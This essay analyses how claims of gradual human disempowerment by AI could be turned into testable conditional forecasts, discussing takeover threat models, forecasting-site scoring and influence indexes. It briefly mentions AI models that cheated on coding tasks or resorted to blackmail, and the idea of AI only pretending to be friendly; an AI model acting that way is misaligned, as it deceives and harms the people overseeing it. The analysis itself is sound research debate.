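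A decade with a coup would not be quiet, but the defender would still have to explain why the gradual process had not run its course. When a patient in a medical trial dies in a car crash, researchers count only the time the patient stayed well, and a forecaster can do the same. Suppose the forecaster expected the probability of disempowerment to rise by 6 percentage points a year after the milestone, and a coup happens after three quiet years. The forecaster had given those three years an 82% chance of being quiet, so they are weak evidence against the forecast. The other seven years of the decade are no evidence either way.

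A defender might also want to count the coup as a success for the claim. Duvenaud thinks weaker ties between citizens and the state would be one cause of a faster takeover. If so, coups should be more common where automation has weakened those ties, which can be tested. But the defender has to say beforehand whether a coup would confirm the claim or end the test. Otherwise they could choose whichever made the claim look better.

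It also matters who ends up in power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson treats AI-enabled coups as a different route to concentrated power. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to think all humans would lose power if AI did what its owners wanted. He asks why the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would compete so hard, or accept so much cultural change, that they lost their own power. A coup that left a general in charge would fit Davidson's account better than an account in which humans as a whole lose control.

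### "People heeded the warning"

This reply is only a possibility so far, but it would be natural, since people who publish warnings usually hope that someone will act on them. Such action can make a forecast false, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can come true because customers withdraw their money.

The reply is legitimate only if the reaction came before the expected loss and affected the process that was supposed to cause it. A constitutional right to a share of the profits from AI might qualify, because it would make people's income depend less on the government's goodwill. A few speeches and voluntary pledges would not. There are new laws or protests about AI almost every year, so a defender who accepts any reaction will always find one.

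A further prediction is that people will lose influence where nobody reacted. Suppose ten countries take strong precautions and ten similar ones take none. If people keep their influence in all twenty, the precautions probably weren't the reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because countries whose citizens already had strong control over their government might be more likely to act, and precautions in a large country could also protect its neighbours.

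A defender who gives this reply would also have to concede that Duvenaud was too pessimistic in predicting that politicians' promises of human oversight would achieve nothing. If voters did get effective protection, the danger may still have been real, but it was easier to avoid than he thought.

### What the replies can excuse together

Each reply could be correct in some decade. Together, they cover nearly everything that might happen.

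| What people find in 2036 | Reply that saves the claim | Where the reply stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do most jobs | AI is not ready yet | In print, about AI takeover (S.K.) |
| AI can do most jobs, but few organisations use it | Adoption is slow | In print, as an expected delay (80,000 Hours) |
| AI does most of the work and people live well | They have less say than before | In print (Kulveit and colleagues) |
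| Measures of people's say are steady | The measures are corrupt or ambiguous | In print (80,000 Hours) |
| A small group has seized power | A faster takeover came first | In print as a forecast, possible as an excuse (80,000 Hours) |
| People have protected their influence with new laws | They heeded the warning | Possible |

If all these defences are allowed, the only decade that could count against the claim is one in which AI does most of the work, reliable tests show that people still influence decisions, and nobody has staged a coup or taken precautions. Even then, a defender who never specified the lag between the milestone and disempowerment could ask for more time.

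A numerical example shows what is wrong with using the replies this way. Suppose a forecaster says in 2027 that there is a 60% chance that measured human influence will fall by 2037. No fall is measured, and the forecaster explains that there was always a 30% chance of each of four obstacles: AI would not be ready, organisations would not use it, the measures would miss the loss, or society would protect itself. If these were independent, the chance of avoiding all four was 0.7⁴, or about 24%. On the threshold version, the forecast should therefore have been at most 24%, even if people were certain to lose influence when none of the obstacles arose.

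An excuse likely enough to be convincing after a failed forecast should have lowered the forecast beforehand. If each of the four events had a 10% chance, a forecast of 60% would have been reasonable, because the chance of avoiding them all was about 66%. But then the forecaster would need good evidence that one of these fairly unlikely events had happened.

### Whether backlash makes the claim easier to test

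In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In these scenarios, for example, companies that profit from automation buy political influence and use it to automate more. Jedlička thinks such scenarios also need negative feedback, in which harm provokes resistance that slows the process down. People heeding a warning is one example of such feedback.

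His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. But the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it.

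The criticism applies more to the paper than to Duvenaud, who expects a lot of activism and thinks states will restrict protest in response. Jedlička goes further and argues that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity", and it could happen before any of the milestones that forecasters use.

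Adding backlash could easily make the claim harder to refute. Suppose that AI use would reduce people's influence by 2 points a year on some index, and that each year people win back a fraction b of what they have lost so far. If L is the total loss, then

L next year = L + 2 − bL.

Without any resistance, b is 0 and people lose 20 points in ten years. If b is 0.2, they lose about 9 points in that time, and the loss eventually levels off at 10. If b is 1, the loss never exceeds 2. A defender who can choose b after the decade can therefore explain any loss between 2 and 20 points.

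The same addition makes the claim more testable if researchers estimate b from separate evidence. They could use the first five years to measure how quickly strikes, elections and court cases reverse losses, and then predict the next five. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, so researchers could compare them. They could do both tests before AI is able to do most human work.

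Jedlička acknowledges that he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios, and that they may operate over years or decades. Revolts could fail and strengthen the existing order, or succeed and overturn it. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden uprising interrupts them. He is probably right that the smooth version is unrealistic, but his alternative, as it stands, is compatible with a slow decline, a revolution or a calm decade.

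### The charge that stories of doom cannot fail

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the best-known recent complaint about untestable predictions of AI catastrophe, has a different target, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained with anything like current methods will develop goals very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuing them. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer.

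Barnett and colleagues want a theory about superintelligent AI to also make testable predictions about earlier systems. Without such predictions, they consider the theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligent AI that already exists. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily companies would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with this. They compare the suspicion that friendly AI is only pretending to the suspicion that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison everyone.

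S.K.'s point about capability answers part of this well. If no current model could take over, we should expect no attempts whether or not the book is right, so their absence is almost no evidence either way. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument for expecting them still counts.

The reply does not cover the whole theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training already gives AI strange goals, and they cite models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the incidents fit human-like motives better than alien ones. S.K. counters with GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is harder to call human. The best defence of the book is therefore to separate its two predictions. Takeover attempts should appear only when AI could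 succeed, but odd goals should appear now, so current models can provide evidence for or against the second prediction.

Much of this dispute has no bearing on gradual disempowerment, in which AI may do exactly what its owners ask. A decade of perfectly obedient AI would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but not against Kulveit and colleagues'. The demand for predictions about the years before the milestone still applies to gradual disempowerment. The threshold version makes almost no predictions about people's political influence in those years, while the continuous version does.

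Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage before it becomes very powerful. They compare this stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems during this stage. If they are right, a loss of human influence should also be visible while it is still partial. Gradual disempowerment could still be a difficult case for them, because Duvenaud doubts that seeing a problem is enough to correct it. He points out that everyone can see companies becoming more bureaucratic, yet it keeps happening.

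### Acting before the evidence is in

Defenders sometimes answer a demand for evidence by saying that proof would come too late. Kulveit and colleagues think that lost influence would be effectively impossible to recover. Duvenaud says that people now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating, and that by the time better technology makes coordination easier, they may have too little influence left to shape it. A commenter on the Mechanize essay similarly argues that, with superintelligence, we shouldn't expect to know where the point of no return is, so we should stop well before it.

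This is an argument about what to do, and it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. A house fire would be disastrous, but that does not make it likely. The size of the loss matters when someone weighs a precaution against its cost. If p is the probability of the loss, V its size, e the share of cases in which the precaution would prevent it and C the cost, the precaution is worth taking when

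p × e × V > C.

Suppose the loss is 100 units and the precaution would prevent a fifth of cases. If the precaution costs 2 units, it is worth taking when p, the probability of the loss, is above 10%. If it costs 5 units, p has to be above 25%. In the earlier example, the combined probability of the two versions of the claim was 50% before the decade, 45% after a decade in which capability stalled and 15% after one in which AI did most of the work. If we use these figures for p, both precautions are still worthwhile at 45%, but only the cheaper one is at 15%. So a quiet decade can be evidence against the claim without changing what people should do, while stronger evidence can make an expensive precaution no longer worthwhile.

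Irreversibility is also an argument against some precautions. Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but he calls this very scary too, because a badly designed system could lock people into a bad future. He also said in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody should make large sacrifices on his word, especially if that meant attacking liberalism. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that a later government could undo, such as monitoring how AI is used or testing whether officials can still overrule it.

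### The sceptics' matching defences

Sceptics of the claim have replies that could protect their own position just as well. One is that new human tasks will appear. Duvenaud reports the objection that he and his co-authors commit the "lump of labour" fallacy, which is to assume that the amount of work to do is fixed. Sceptics add that even if AI is better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at, and someone will gain by hiring them at some wage.

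Duvenaud grants both points but thinks hiring people may not be worth the trouble. He says employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. Suppose AI has driven prices so low that an hour of someone's work is worth $4 to a firm, and that supervising the person and correcting their mistakes costs $5. The firm would turn the person away even if they worked for free. Wiblin adds that AI might eventually do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed them.

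The sceptics' reply is legitimate if they say roughly how many new jobs to expect, at what pay and how soon after AI takes over the old ones. It becomes protective if they answer each year of rising unemployment by saying that the new jobs are still coming. Duvenaud himself says that people are right to be sceptical, because workers have always warned that automation would ruin them and it has generally turned out for the best. But past machines left plenty of other work for humans, so that record is weaker evidence about machines that can also do the new tasks. New jobs would also leave the political question open if the people doing them were easy to replace.

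Another defence is that new technology always spreads slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan have made a serious case for this in print, citing specific obstacles such as clinical trials. The defence would become an excuse if sceptics gave no rate of adoption that would prove them wrong. Sceptics who cite slow adoption also cannot present ten years without disempowerment as proof that AI is safe, because if organisations have barely used AI, those years are little evidence of what will happen when they do.

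A third defence is that AI is not yet really substituting for people. Suppose an AI drafts every contract at a law firm and a lawyer signs each one. The sceptic says the AI is only assisting the lawyer, and may be right. The firm could test this by planting errors in the drafts, as the welfare office did with its refusals, or by comparing the contracts with ones that no lawyer had reviewed. If the lawyers add nothing that clients would miss, their signatures do not show that the firm needs them. If the sceptic still denies that this is substitution because a human is involved, almost no degree of automation could meet the sceptic's definition.

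## How to write conditional predictions that can fail

People could argue for years about whether a law firm still needs the lawyer who signs its AI-drafted contracts, because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as replacing a lawyer. Researchers can agree on such definitions more easily now than in 2036, when each side will know which definition favours it. "People will lose their influence once AI does most of the work" is a fair summary of the claim, but nobody could say whether it had come true. A usable prediction has to state:

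- a milestone with a named measure, such as AI doing 40% of the paid work that people did in 2026, according to a yearly audit;
- an outcome with a direction and a size, such as a fall of at least 6 points in some measure of influence;
- whose influence the prediction is about;
- a time limit, such as five years after the milestone;
- the earlier trend, so that an old decline does not count as a new one;
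- a rival forecast of the same outcome;
- a date by which a missing milestone counts against what the forecaster said about the speed of AI progress.

The size matters because every measure of influence contains errors. Suppose that pollsters ask the public about 100 proposals a year, half of which turn out to be popular, and that researchers count how many become law within two years. If 50% of the popular proposals and 20% of the unpopular ones pass, the gap of 30 points is a rough measure of how closely policy follows public opinion. With only 50 proposals in each group, the standard error of the gap is

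√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 points, so the gap could change by 10 points from one year to the next through luck alone. Pooling ten countries over five years would give 2,500 proposals in each group and reduce the error to about 1.3 points. A forecaster who expects a fall of 3 points would learn nothing from one country in one year.

The trend matters because the gap may already be shrinking. If it has narrowed by 0.3 points a year since 2000, at that rate it will be 3 points smaller in ten years even if AI has no effect. But extending the trend gives only a crude baseline, especially for quantities such as employment that also depend on an ageing population. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which announces a Metaculus project, describes a better baseline, in which forecasters also answer conditional questions about a world without further AI progress. The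 difference between their two sets of answers is their estimate of AI's future effect.

A prediction needs a rival forecast, because an outcome that both sides predicted cannot favour either one. Rival forecasts already exist for employment. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a striking divergence between Metaculus forecasts and the projections of institutions such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Comparable forecasts of political influence are much harder to find.

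The final date prevents a forecaster from waiting forever for the milestone without being proved wrong. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Anyone who adopts that forecast gives the system a 75% chance of existing by October 2036. If it doesn't exist by then, that counts against their belief about AI progress.

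### Whose influence

Kulveit and colleagues write about humanity as a whole, but much of their argument concerns people who depend on wages. Davidson's objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that power would concentrate among a few humans, rests partly on who owns capital. When wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but humans with money would still decide what to pay for.

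A numerical example shows why the prediction must name a group. Suppose that labour receives 60% of national income and capital 40%, and that the poorest 90% of people get 70% of the wages and 20% of the capital income. Their share of all income is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. If labour's share then falls to 10%, theirs falls to 25%. A prediction that most people would lose out would be right, but a prediction that humans would lose out to AI would be wrong, because humans would still receive all the income.

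Davidson guesses that a world where every human loses power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He reasons that the leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers and deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He also tried to build the best case against this view and found it more convincing than he expected. In that case, he imagines around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs selling AIs that do not seek power but pursue some worthless aims of their own. Owners who tolerate these aims gain an advantage over other people and adopt ideologies that justify it. Those who object use less AI and control a shrinking share of resources.

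Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by measuring whose wishes predict what companies and governments do. If Davidson's main view is right, the wishes of large shareholders and senior officials should continue to predict this, while everyone else's stop doing so. In the scenario he built against that view, the wishes of the powerful should eventually stop predicting it too. A fall in ordinary voters' influence would fit both outcomes, so it could not show which was happening.

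### How forecasting sites score a conditional question

Metaculus lets users forecast conditional questions in pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* uses the example of whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share. Users gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, a 56% chance of falling in value if Bing reached that share and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

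Ignoring the other forecast may look like an easy way out for the forecaster, but the alternatives would reward the wrong number. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Consider again the forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of reaching the milestone, and people a 20% chance of losing their influence if it does. If the site cancels the question when AI misses the milestone, the expected penalty for a forecast p is

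0.1 × [0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²],

which is smallest when p is 20%, so honesty is the best policy. If the site instead counted a missed milestone as "no loss of influence", the best answer would be 2%, the probability that both events happen. If it counted the prediction as true, like a material conditional, the best answer would be 92%.

A question with a 90% chance of being cancelled gives forecasters little reason to work hard on it, and nobody may ever learn whether they were right. Cancellation becomes more likely when a question depends on a chain of conditions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters whether progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and whether extreme effects on society would follow if it did. If AI had a 30% chance of matching those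 researchers, and progress then had a 20% chance of more than tripling in speed, the question about society would have only a 6% chance of counting.

Metaculus's paired format helps somewhat, because one of the two forecasts always counts. For gradual disempowerment, the forecast for a world without the milestone is also informative, because the continuous and threshold versions predict different outcomes there. Predictions at partial levels of automation help more. AI will probably do a tenth of today's work in several countries before it does nearly all of it anywhere, so a series of predictions at rising levels would give some results early. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* explains that the condition has to be a yes-or-no event but the outcome can be a quantity, so forecasters can also state how large a loss they expect at each level.

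Some live forecasts have both a milestone and a time limit. One older Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, is whether growth will reach at least 30% in any of the 15 years after the milestone. Its 166 forecasters put the chance at 59%. Another question is what share of the US population will have a job five years after AGI. That share has been around 60% in recent years. In October 2026, Metaculus users gave a median forecast of 39.7%, with the middle half of the probability between 17.7% and 55.6%.

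That median conflicts less than it seems to with the much milder one in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, where forecasters expect total employment to be only 4% lower in 2035. The median forecast for AGI is November 2030, which implies only about a 50% chance that five years will have passed since AGI by late 2035, and an overall median does not reflect how bad the worse half of outcomes is. The 1% chance in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) is also weak evidence of what AGI would do to jobs, because AGI may not arrive until after 2030.

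The employment question has two weaknesses. First, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.'s employment to population* (2024) closes on 1 January 2036. Unless the site extends it, it can cover only an AGI that arrives by the end of 2030, so it may close just before it becomes useful. Second, employment might fall to 40% because citizens voted for a generous income and early retirement, rather than because they lost power. The question had 28 forecasters in October, close to the median of 27 per question that Metaculus reports.

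### Finding questions worth asking

It is easy to write hundreds of conditional predictions, but most would change nobody's mind. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for a systematic way to find the useful ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how much each one would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. In this study, the outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. That is more extreme than gradual disempowerment, so the study is mainly useful for its method.

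The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and their answers helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, while 11 experts answered a few each.

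To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated their value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their own opinion. It depends both on the size of the change and on how likely each answer is. If c is the event in the question and U is extinction, the value is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

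D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Dividing by the largest possible value gives the fraction of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance but would have raised that to 10% if a certain event happened. The same forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance. The formula scores the event at 25% of the maximum, which is high for something so unlikely. An event scores close to zero if it is almost certain or would barely change the estimate.

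The researchers compared the questions from the interviews with the AI questions that had the most users on the sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average about nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Popular questions are a weak comparison because people often choose them for being interesting in themselves, even when the answer would tell forecasters little about extinction, such as whether an AI will beat a grandmaster at chess.

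The ninefold figure also rests on the opinions of seven or eight people. The superforecaster in the example above raised the average value of one question from about 0.5% to 3.55%. Opinions also changed for other reasons. The superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up the next year, mostly because one of them went from 1% to 4.2%. Conditional forecasts were difficult even for people with excellent records, who often gave contradictory answers at first. The study measured how much people expected to change their minds, and it should become clearer after 2030 whether they will and whether they would be right to.

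### The question about administrative disempowerment

Among the questions resolving in 2030, both groups found the same one most informative. An expert had suggested a warning sign in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative matter, and the response is inadequate. In the final wording, the answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of the following in some country:

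- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a substantial part of their money for a year or more, or block domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, including by throwing out their votes;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports;
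- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

This is far more precise than "people lose influence", but it no longer requires an inadequate response, so the answer would be yes even if a government apologised and repaired the damage after a year. Ordinary administration might also come close to some of the limits. The background to the question includes the nearly 800,000 accounts that British banks froze in 2019/20 on suspicion of financial crime. That would be more than 1% of the population if each account belonged to a different person, although many freezes presumably end within a year. A dictator who used AI to stop opponents from travelling would count too, even though that is some humans controlling others.

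The five experts who answered gave the event a 37% chance on average. If it happened, they would multiply their estimate of extinction by 1.9. McCaslin and colleagues apply that factor to the whole expert group's average of 17%, which gives about 32%. A person who held these averages would have to lower their estimate to about 8% if 2030 passed without the event, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 17%. The superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance and would multiply their estimate by 13 on average, but nearly all of that increase comes from the one person with the hundredfold change.

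Later forecasts vary widely. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. Manifold's play-money version stood at 34% in December 2025, but the market was tiny. In another Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people stood at 34% if the event happens and 8% if it does not. These figures nearly match the experts', but apparently only two people had traded, so the match is probably a coincidence.

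The question has a date, an outcome and a size, but no milestone. If 2030 passes without such an event, a defender of gradual disempowerment can still say that AI was not ready. Adding "within five years of AI handling half of a country's benefit, banking and border decisions" would make it an adoption-indexed prediction. A yearly count of people locked out by human officials would provide the trend.

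### Indexes of influence, adoption and readiness

A single question can miss most of what matters, so several groups are combining many questions into indexes. The most relevant is the Gradual Disempowerment Index that Duvenaud's colleagues are planning, which was apparently still unpublished in December 2026. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the index would give people who disagree with him an easier way to respond than writing a paper or coming on a podcast.

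He said that one of the main obstacles is defining agency for a group. The index has to specify what it means for people to want something together and be unable to get it. That is hard when they disagree, or when an AI has influenced what they want. Wiblin added that no figure a statistical agency collects, such as GDP or life satisfaction, would definitely fall during gradual disempowerment. AI advice might also strengthen people at first and weaken them later, so the index could rise for years before it fell.

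Comparing which popular and unpopular proposals become law avoids part of the problem, because it requires only that a majority has an opinion on each proposal. But the comparison would not detect a government that always obeyed the public after its AI had told the public what to think. Researchers could look for this by asking some people for their opinions before they consult an AI and others afterwards.

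In July 2026, Metaculus listed two indexes on related subjects, an AI Diffusion Index with 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030 and an AGI 2030 Readiness Index with eight questions. According to Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, the eight came from a workshop in November 2024, where participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose what they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. One question is whether every leading AI lab will be collaborating with another on safety research at the start of 2030, and 51 forecasters gave this an 11% chance.

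Metaculus weights the forecasts and combines them into a single number between −100 and 100. This makes a trend easy to follow but can hide changes that cancel out. If new laws made voting rights safer while companies stopped sharing safety research, the index might not move. The Diffusion Index could help establish whether a country has reached a milestone, and the Readiness Index could help establish whether institutions have adapted, but neither is designed to measure how much say citizens have.

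The independent website *Tracking AI Influence* collects signs of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and decision-making, and links them to gradual disempowerment. These signs are evidence of AI's adoption more than of its effects.

### Three sample predictions

The following predictions are illustrations. Their numbers show the form a prediction could take and are not estimates of what will happen.

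All three use the gap between popular and unpopular proposals, which starts at 30 points. Pollsters count a proposal as popular if most of the least wealthy 90% of people support it. To track the milestone, auditors draw a fixed sample of the tasks people were paid to do in 2026. Each year they check what share of this work AI does while people spend less than a tenth of their former time on it.

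This is stricter than existing measures. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates what share of US work hours generative AI assists, but people still work those hours. Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the share to be 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*.

1. Low substitution: within five years of AI doing 10% of the sampled work, the gap will be at least 2 points below its earlier trend.
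2. Middle: within five years of AI doing 40%, it will be at least 6 points below.
3. Near-complete: within ten years of AI doing 90%, it will be at least 15 points below.

Researchers would pool ten named countries and count the years from when each one reached a given level of AI use. If influence falls exactly in step with AI use, the continuous version implies a loss of 3 points for every 10% of the work that AI does. That means losses of about 3, 12 and 27 points at 10%, 40% and 90%, if AI's share stays at each level. The threshold version implies almost no loss at 10% and 40% and a large one at 90%. A sceptic expects the gap to follow its trend at all three levels. The table gives the answer under each view and, in brackets, the probability that someone who holds that view might assign to the predicted fall.

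| Prediction | Threshold version | Continuous version | Sceptic | Uncertainty the result would remove | Chance of a result by 2045 | Uncertainty removed × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10%) | No (15%) | Yes (70%) | No (15%) | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Middle (40%) | No (10%) | Yes (85%) | No (5%) | 14% | 50% | 7% |
| Near-complete (90%) | Yes (80%) | Yes (90%) | No (5%) | 53% | 10% | 5% |

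The last three columns apply the value of information to the question of whether either version of the claim is right. The starting probabilities are the same as in the quiet-decade example: 30% for the threshold version, 20% for the continuous version and 50% for neither. The low prediction is nearly certain to produce a result, but a fall of 3 points is hard to distinguish from measurement error. A result from the near-complete prediction would remove about half of the uncertainty, but there will probably be no such result by 2045. The middle prediction therefore has the highest expected value in this example. That would change if the chance of a near-complete result by 2045 were above about 13%.

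The middle prediction mostly tests the continuous version. If the gap stays on its trend after AI has done 40% of the work for five years, the probability of the continuous version drops from 20% to about 4%, while that of the threshold version rises from 30% to about 35%. Supporters of the threshold version and sceptics would both have expected this result, so only the near-complete prediction can separate them. Scoring each country separately as well as in the pool would provide the first evidence as soon as one country had automated nearly everything and the ten years had passed. With 500 proposals over ten years, one country's figures would have a standard error of about 4 points, small enough to detect a fall of 15.
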